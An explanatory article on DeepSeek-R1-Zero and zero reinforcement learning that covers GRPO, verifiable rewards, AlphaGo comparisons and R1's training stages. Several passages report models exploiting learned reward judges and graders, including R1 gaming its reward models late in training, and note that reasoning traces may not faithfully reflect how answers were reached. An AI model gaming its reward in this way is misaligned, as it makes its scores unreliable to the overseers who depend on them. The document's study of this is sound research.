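# Reinforcement learning from a base model without human demonstrations: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successors

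## Learning to reason with and without human demonstrations

Reinforcement learning from a base model, or zero RL, uses trial and error to train a language model to reason. The model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. The developer starts from a model that has only learned to predict text, and never trains it on worked solutions.

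The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Until then, developers had usually trained a model to imitate good answers before using reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped the imitation step. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model's score on a hard American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Researchers still disagree about what skipping imitation gained or lost, and about how much of this result came from the human writing the model had already been trained on.

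### How developers build a language model

The first stage is pretraining. A neural network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts these weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or another exam question, since its training text contains both kinds of continuation. R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books.

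Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developer collects demonstrations, which for reasoning means problems with the solution worked out step by step, and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. A person may write them, or another model may. Mathematically little changes from pretraining. Both stages typically minimise the same quantity,

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to the token $x_t$ that really came next after the tokens $x_{<t}$ before it. The difference lies in the text, which is now small, selected and written to show the behaviour that the developer wants.

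In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of copying a given text. Each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For chatbots, the score often comes from a second model trained to predict what people prefer. Scoring can be simpler for mathematics and programming problems.

Given the problem 17 × 6, the model might write "ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, together 102" and then answer 102. The working before the answer is the trace. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute by checking the outcome. In this example, the score is 1 if the answer is 102 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the trace. For a programming task, the program runs the submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness is hard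 to determine automatically.

Zero RL is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that starts from the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. R1-Zero is the standard example.

Studies in this field often measure success with pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over attempts, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of two problems, solving the first 8 times and the second never. Its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@16 is 50%. If training makes it solve the first problem every time but the second still never, its pass@1 doubles to 50% while its pass@16 stays the same. The model has become more reliable without solving any new problems, and researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning does more than this.

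### What people still supply

A reasoning model can receive five kinds of human input, and zero RL removes only one of them, human demonstrations.

| Human input | Example | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Zero RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web pages, e-books | Yes | Yes |
| Problems | Competition questions | Yes | Yes |
| Reference answers or test cases | "102"; tests for a program | Yes | Yes |
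| Prompt and output format | An instruction to reason first, then answer | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations | Worked solutions to imitate | Yes | No |

The remaining four differ widely in how much human reasoning they carry. A reference answer carries almost none, because a right-or-wrong reward gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas a demonstration spells out every step. The prompt carries a little more. DeepSeek prompted the model to think through the problem before answering, and based part of the reward on whether it put the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The choice of problems determines which skills the model practices.

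Zero RL removes human demonstrations as a separate stage of training, but pretraining has already exposed the model to many of them. Textbooks, forum answers and commented code are full of worked solutions and other written reasoning.

### The bitter lesson and the two AlphaGos

The idea that human knowledge can hold a machine back is older than language models. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton described a pattern that recurred over seventy years of research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their system, which helps at first, but then progress flattens and a cruder approach overtakes them by using far more computation for search and learning. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding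 of the game. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton argued that in practice knowledge and computation compete for researchers' time, and that knowledge-heavy designs get complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He did not say the two have to conflict. His essay also counts deep learning on "huge training sets" among the successes. In speech recognition those sets are recordings of people talking, so the essay alone does not make clear whether the bitter lesson counts against a system that learns from human text.

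The game of Go offered a cleaner test. To build AlphaGo, the program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, DeepMind trained a network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it by reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and played only against itself. On each turn, a search guided by the network looked ahead and usually found a stronger move than the network alone would have picked. Training then taught the network to match the search's choices and predict the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

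That score overstates the harm done by training on human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues credited two design changes with roughly 600 points each on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Two other comparisons are better evidence of the human data's effect. In the first, the team trained an identical network only to predict expert moves. It was stronger at first and predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. In the second, a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had the same algorithm and architecture but used human data and hand-made input features.

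The match against Master is the relevant one for language models because it compares reinforcement learning alone with human examples plus reinforcement learning. The self-taught program was clearly better, but by a much smaller margin than a score of 100 to 0 would suggest. It also played differently, rediscovering standard corner sequences that professionals use but later preferring variations that nobody had known.

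### Training on a model's own correct traces

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a related idea to language. The researchers prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with a handful of questions and written-out reasoning for each. For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, people wrote ten of these examples. The model then generated a reasoning trace and an answer for every question in the training set. The researchers discarded the traces that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the cycle with the improved model until its scores stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained on thousands of its own traces and reached 72.5%, 12.5 points better than fine-tuning GPT-J to answer directly and about level with a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

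Zelikman and colleagues showed that this filtering approximates a standard reinforcement learning update. Write $x_i$ for a problem, $y_i$ for its reference answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ for the trace and answer that the model produces. If $J$ is the expected number of correct answers, the direction in which to change the weights is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\;\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

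The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. A correct attempt therefore raises the probability of everything the model wrote, including the trace, while a wrong attempt contributes nothing. Later algorithms, including DeepSeek's, refine this by comparing attempts with one another, but a problem that the model never solves still gives it no correct attempt to learn from.

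This happened in STaR, whose training loop stalled when the model could solve no new problems. To restart it, STaR showed the model the correct answer, asked for a trace that led there, and trained on that trace as if there had been no hint. The loop also needs a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic. But surprisingly little ability can be enough. GPT-J, prompted with worked examples, got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right and almost none of the longer ones, but after 16 rounds it reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits. The hints made this improvement especially fast, so correct attempts alone do not explain all of it.

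### Where the comparison with AlphaGo Zero fails

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but it started from a pretrained model rather than from random weights. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because a game of Go has a winner however badly both sides play, so even its first games provided a training signal. Random text provides almost none, since a network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. Reinforcement learning on written problems therefore needs a model that already produces plausible solutions some of the time, and R1-Zero got that ability from pretraining on human text.

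R1-Zero is structurally closer to the first AlphaGo, which also imitated people on a large scale and then improved by trial and error. Between these two stages, DeepSeek cut out a second, more selective round of imitation that AlphaGo never had. Self-play gives a Go program new positions for as long as it runs, against an opponent that improves at the same rate, whereas R1-Zero trained on a fixed set of problems with stored answers.

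### Do demonstrations set a ceiling?

Guo and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving out human demonstrations. They argued that a model which copies human reasoning can do no better than its examples, and will miss better ways of reasoning that people would not use. They also made the more modest claim that human solutions are often poor training material because they leave out the reflection and checking that a solver needs.

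Imitating humans does not cap the performance of a system that goes on to learn by trial and error, so the bolder claim is too strong if taken literally. AlphaGo started by imitating human moves and went on to beat one of the best players alive. AlphaGo Master also used human data, and it beat top professionals 60 games to 0. Imitation may instead start the search in a region that people have already explored and make the system less likely to leave it, which would fit Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero. The modest claim would hold even if human reasoning were the best possible, so long as people write down only part of it.

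David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton argued more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the useful supply of human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out, and that by definition it doesn't contain new theorems or discoveries. Imitation also passes on human mistakes. They wrote that a machine trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and that moving beyond each way of thinking required interacting with the world. They cited DeepSeek's result as an early sign of the shift to learning from experience.

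Silver and Sutton's examples rely more on human data than their argument suggests. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system for formal mathematics that they discuss first, was exposed to about a hundred thousand human proofs before it generated a hundred million of its own. They class STaR as a method tied to human thinking because human experts determine the correct answers, yet they class DeepSeek's method as one that replaces expert data with self-generated data, although DeepSeek also checked answers against stored references. The ceiling they describe seems to apply to systems that never go beyond imitation, and they have little objection to systems that start with it.

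### Or does the ability come from pretraining?

A different expectation is that reinforcement learning mainly leads the model to do more often what the base model already does occasionally (elicitation). The alternative is that the trained model solves problems the base model would practically never have solved (expansion).

Guo and colleagues stated the elicitation view clearly in DeepSeek's own paper, concluding that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation unlock it. They attributed this potential to the mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which let the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen.

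The paper's claims that human examples limit a model and that human text made it capable are compatible if pretraining gives the model many possible approaches and demonstrations narrow them. But then removing the demonstrations only raises the limit to the approaches pretraining supplied. To get further, gains have to compound, so that a step that succeeds once in a thousand attempts becomes routine and the model can then solve problems that need several such steps in a row. GPT-J's progress on addition, which was made with hints, suggests that this can happen on a simple task. The two expectations differ on whether it happens on hard ones.

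### Sutton's objection

Sutton himself makes the more basic objection that imitation does not give a model a good prior, meaning a sensible set of first guesses. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that such a prior lets a model get some answers right and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that a language model learns what a person would say, which is different from learning what will happen. It has no goal, he said, and in normal operation it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. He argued that first guesses count as knowledge only if there is a truth for them to be about.

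Patel asked Sutton why one could not begin with a language model and add the learning afterwards. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the approach they started with. He conceded more on mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof and the work resembles planning more than learning how the physical world behaves. The answer check gives zero RL both a goal and a ground truth, so this part of his complaint applies less to R1-Zero than to the hope of extending its method to the world at large.

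The historical argument about human text still applies even when answers can be checked. In Sequoia Capital's podcast conversation *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they turned huge amounts of computation into ability but will run up against the finite stock of writing they learn from. By that standard, zero RL removes the item in the last line of the table above but leaves the one in the first line, which is by far the largest.

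Silver has since set out to remove that one too. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to train agents purely from their interaction with an environment. Sequoia Capital, one of its backers, describes the starting point in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "no pre-training, no human data". Lightspeed, another backer, announced the company's seed round in *Move 37, Ten Years On* (April 2026).

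## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: how it was trained and what it achieved

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights that uses about 37 billion of them per token. DeepSeek then updated the weights 10,400 times, using about 5.3 million attempted answers that the model had written itself. R1-Zero had no other training after the base model, so any difference between the two must come from these updates.

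### From a question to 16 attempts

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek placed every question inside a fixed template that a solution would naturally continue. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the template introduces a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it, first reasoning "in the mind" and then answering. It specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, and ends with the question and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which the model then writes. The template includes no advice on how to reason, such as to check the result or try another method, because DeepSeek wanted to see which habits developed without it.

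The model writes 16 attempts at each question. They differ because the software picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. At first, an attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or roughly 25,000 English words.

DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, covering 512 questions. It shuffled the attempts, split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights once per batch, using each attempt only once. Each update is one training step.

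The questions came from mathematics contests up to the level of the International Olympiad, programming contests, bug reports in real software, multiple-choice science tests and logic puzzles. The number of different questions is unclear. At 32 questions a step, the run covered about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but its table of reasoning problems adds up to only about 80,000.

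### Why only the outcome counts

The reward is the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward, which scores the answer as right or wrong, and a format reward for putting the reasoning between the proper tags. In mathematics, the model has to put its answer in a marked box so that a program can find it. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning, and the finished model's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

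DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as the judge because it had seen models exploit such judges during long training runs. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example of such exploitation from the later work on R1, in which the model's score from a learned judge of helpfulness kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell.

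The team had also tried to reward good reasoning directly with a process reward model, a network that grades each step of a solution. But in general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels were unreliable, and people could not label enough steps by hand. The model being trained could also exploit the grader. The grader was useful for choosing among finished answers, but DeepSeek judged that its benefit in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

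DeepSeek also tried and abandoned an approach based on AlphaGo. It prompted the model to divide its solutions into tagged steps and searched through possible continuations, guided by a value model that estimates how promising a partial solution is. It then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game. When the team limited how many the search could explore, it could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also found it difficult to train a value model good enough to guide each step. DeepSeek adds that these failures do not show that either approach cannot work.

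The closest parallel with AlphaGo Zero would have been tree search, which AlphaGo Zero used to produce its own training targets. Tree search failed in DeepSeek's experiments, and R1-Zero could learn only from differences among its own attempts.

### How GRPO compares the attempts

The algorithm that makes this comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "policy" is the model and the "group" is the set of 16 attempts at one question. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, GRPO computes an advantage for it:

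$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only the accuracy reward counts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A correct attempt then gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and a wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Wrong attempts therefore affect training here, whereas they contributed nothing in STaR's training loop.

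The same formula gives these values for other groups:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A success or failure counts for more when it is rare. If all 16 attempts at a question succeed or all fail, they get the same accuracy reward, and the model learns nothing about solving problems from that question. It can still learn to use the tags from the format reward, but once every attempt uses them, this reward adds the same amount to all 16 totals and cancels out when the mean is subtracted.

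GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a correct attempt included two dead ends, the update makes those dead ends more likely too. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reviewed the work for the journal Nature. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all*, he concluded from this that it is strange to reward only outcomes and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process."

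Averaging weakens the objection to some extent. A useless detour should appear in wrong attempts about as often as in right ones, so over millions of attempts the rewards and penalties for it tend to cancel, while a step that helps is reinforced overall. Rewarding outcomes can therefore improve the process. But this doesn't make the trace a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, which was Kambhampati's broader concern, because training favours any text that tends to come before a correct answer, whether or not that text describes the computation that produced the answer.

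### Keeping each update small

The full objective adds two safeguards to the advantage. For a question $q$ with $G = 16$ attempts $o_1, \dots, o_G$, training maximises the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

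Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the attempts and $\pi_\theta$ is the current model. They differ because training makes 16 updates from each set of attempts, so by the last one the model has already changed 15 times. The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more or less likely attempt $i$ has become since it was written.

Clipping limits how far an update can change the probability of an attempt. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, training stops reinforcing a correct attempt once it has become 20% more likely, and stops discouraging a wrong one once it has become 20% less likely. DeepSeek warned that a low limit discards the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, it chose an extremely loose limit, $\varepsilon = 10$. A correct attempt could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied,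 and the lower limit of −9 never applied, because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

The other safeguard is the penalty $D_i$, an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

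The penalty is zero when the current model and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give the attempt the same probability, and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave it a weight $\beta$ of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed R1-Zero's drift from the base model but didn't limit the total drift, as it would have if the reference had always been the base model.

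GRPO's main attraction is that it takes less compute than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm. PPO judges attempts with the help of a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer and is usually about as large as the model being trained. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, point out that this prediction is hard to learn when typically only the last token earns a reward. Long traces make it harder, because the model may later reverse what it wrote earlier. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so R1-Zero's results probably don't depend on a special property of GRPO.

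### The base model has to succeed first

If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^{16}$. At a success rate of 10%, about 81% of groups contain a correct attempt. At 1% the figure falls to 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. R1-Zero trained on each question only once or twice, so it would almost certainly have learned nothing from a question it solved once in a thousand attempts.

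This is the first reason the base model matters. Kambhampati told Science News that training takes a correct answer already among the model's most likely guesses and makes it the most likely one. This elicitation view describes a single update well.

Gains could still compound over thousands of updates. If practice on easier questions raised the model's chance of answering a harder one correctly from 0.1% to 1% before that question came up, the model would be about nine times as likely to produce at least one correct attempt to learn from. This requires that the model can sometimes answer enough of the questions correctly when training starts.

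At the start of training, DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. On MATH, the model began at about 78% on problems of the second-highest difficulty and 55% on the hardest.

The multiple-choice science questions offer four to eight options. Even with eight, blind guessing would produce at least one correct attempt in 88% of groups. The model therefore usually has a correct attempt to learn from, but the reasoning in some of these attempts merely preceded a lucky guess.

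### What R1-Zero could do

By the end of training, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 77.9%. When DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem several times and took its most common answer, the score reached 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 55% to 90%.

A natural comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chatbot model. It grew from the same base model through supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for both:

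| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (American high-school mathematics contest) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese high-school mathematics Olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
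| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of open-ended answers) | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero was far ahead on contest problems and science questions, where answers are easy to check, but far behind on following instructions and writing open-ended answers, which its reward did not measure. On IF-Eval it scored below its base model, which got 58.6%. The large gains seem to have been mostly limited to tasks similar to those the reward covered.

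The comparison between R1-Zero and V3 is weaker evidence about the effect of demonstrations. V3's demonstrations taught it to be a general assistant, and it did not get R1-Zero's long training on hard problems, in which the model could reason for thousands of tokens. V3's lower mathematics scores could be due to the demonstrations, the lack of that training or its shorter answers. A fair test would train one copy of the base model on demonstrations of reasoning, then give that copy and an unmodified copy the same reinforcement learning.

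Kambhampati also doubted that a fixed test can separate reasoning from memory, since the answers may have been in the pretraining text. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by removing any text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company conceded that this filter misses paraphrases. The CNMO result is harder to attribute to memory, because DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, before that contest took place. R1-Zero scored higher on CNMO than on AIME.

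### Longer traces and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward included no bonus for length. This probably happened because longer attempts were more often correct, so the updates favoured them. DeepSeek reported that the model increasingly checked its work and explored alternative approaches, and described the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications."

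That description does not fit the last part of the run. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both accuracy and length jumped as a result. The model still learned to use the extra tokens without examples of how to do so.

To measure reflection, three experts drew up a list of ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The model's use of these words rose 5- to 7-fold over the training run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

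These counts are a rough measure. "But" and "however" have many uses other than signalling second thoughts, and longer traces contain more of almost every word. The spikes in "wait" also occur close to the change in the length limit, so they aren't clear evidence that the habit emerged on its own. Other researchers soon examined whether several open base models already wrote this way before reinforcement learning.

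The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x, \qquad a > 1.$$

While solving an equation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero squared both sides twice and got $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back to the beginning. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for its researchers as well as for the model.

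There was good reason to be careful at this point, because squaring an equation can add false solutions. Here only one of the four real solutions of the new equation satisfies the original, and adding all four gives 0, which is wrong. But in the passage that DeepSeek printed, the model then squared both sides again exactly as before, and the passage stops before a final answer. It shows that the model had begun to interrupt itself and start over, but not that it found and corrected a mistake. The better evidence that such restarts were useful is that accuracy rose along with them.

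The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues, appeared in Nature in September 2025 and keeps the example. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after comments from reviewers, but Guo and colleagues still present the moment as one when the model "learns to rethink".

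### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the final run cost $202,000. That excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on other chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters (weights).

Training the base model took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, according to Wang and Kantarcioglu, who cite DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The reinforcement learning therefore took less than 4% as much computing. Scientific American put the cost of the base model at about $6 million.

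These proportions don't measure how much of R1-Zero's ability came from each stage, since a short stage of training can change behaviour a great deal. The method spread so quickly because anyone with a capable base model could try it for a small fraction of what that model had cost to make, and DeepSeek had released its own base model for anyone to download.

### What the base model had read

The pretraining text included many worked solutions and some machine-written text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company did not add machine-written text on purpose, but some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

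This admission mattered because press reports in January 2025 had said that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American reported that, during the Nature review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepted that its base model, like most others, would have taken in whatever AI-written text was already on the web. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not copied such examples. But he thought, based on other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the result, that copying was not needed to explain it, and that the evidence was by then "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could reach very high performance.

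OpenAI released o1, the first of the new reasoning models, in September 2024. If the base model's knowledge stops in July 2024, as DeepSeek states, its training data cannot include o1's answers. The data would still include step-by-step answers from earlier chatbots, mixed in with far more solutions written by people. Tunstall's point doesn't rule out the influence of this material, because a laboratory that reproduces the method also starts from a base model trained on the web.

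### The smaller models

DeepSeek also ran a control experiment with a base model it had not built, Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It chose this model because it came out in August 2024, too early to have learned from o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the resulting model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, held after the base model's release, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero scored 18.1% and the instruction-tuned version scored 4.6%.

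This is good evidence that the method can raise scores without any text from o1, and the 2025 result makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek went further and concluded that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself. The scores alone don't establish that, because they don't show how the model reasoned. The release date also doesn't rule out worked solutions by people or older chatbots, so the control removes one possible source of demonstrations but not the larger ones.

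It is also hard to reconcile with another of DeepSeek's findings. Early in the project, the team tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and did not benefit from the extra reasoning. The team saw large gains only after moving to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model and advises other researchers to use large ones.

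The final scores seem to support that advice. Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% after similar training, and R1-Zero reached 77.9%. But the three base models differ in training data as well as size, and size cannot explain why one 7-billion-parameter model improved while another did not. The training recipe may have changed between those two experiments. Or Qwen2-Math's specialised pretraining may have enabled it to solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to improve it, despite its small size.

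## DeepSeek-R1: what changed when demonstrations were put back

R1-Zero could solve hard problems, but it followed instructions poorly, its reasoning was hard to read, and after reasoning it gave only a final answer with no explanation. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base model, this time with demonstrations.

DeepSeek published scores for each stage of R1's training. The version trained first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning was worse than R1-Zero at contest mathematics but much better at programming and following instructions. However, most of its demonstrations seem to have come from R1-Zero itself, and the two training runs differed in several other ways.

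### Four stages of training

| Stage | Starting point | Training | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations | Dev1 |
| 2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Dev2 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base again | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Dev3 |
| 4 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems and general requests | R1 |

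DeepSeek calls the first-stage demonstrations "cold-start data" because they give the model a way of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. The second stage used nearly the same settings as R1-Zero's training but added a reward for staying in one language.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate training text for a new model, Dev3. Dev2 attempted each of a large set of problems several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts. It also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, nearly all in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. It then trained Dev3 from the base model instead of continuing from Dev2, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) points out, so Dev3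 learned only by imitation.

The last training stage had 1,700 updates. Programs checked the answers to reasoning problems, and reward models scored responses to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the final 400 updates because R1 learned to exploit them.

### Where the first demonstrations came from

Few of the cold-start demonstrations seem to have been solutions that a person worked out. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the attempts that were both correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these attempts in a conversational style. The company then gave a language model these rewrites as examples and had it rewrite more attempts the same way, and people checked the results.

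DeepSeek-V3 did much of the polishing, translating mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question and adding the explanations that R1-Zero had left out. It also wrote its own short traces for trivial sums such as 1 + 1. V3 had itself been trained on the outputs of a model from the R1 series, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

So people contributed mainly the style of the demonstrations, while most of the reasoning came from R1-Zero. The division isn't exact, because DeepSeek preferred traces that started with understanding the problem and then included reflection and verification, which is a human judgement about how to reason as well as how to write. Marjanović and colleagues also note that the exact make-up of the data is unknown.

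DeepSeek says its motive was mainly product design. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, and DeepSeek thought users would find reasoning in the first person more intuitive. It also warned that this voice could lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that R1's vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices. R1's chatty traces are therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning discovers by itself, and R1-Zero's are better evidence, though harder to read.

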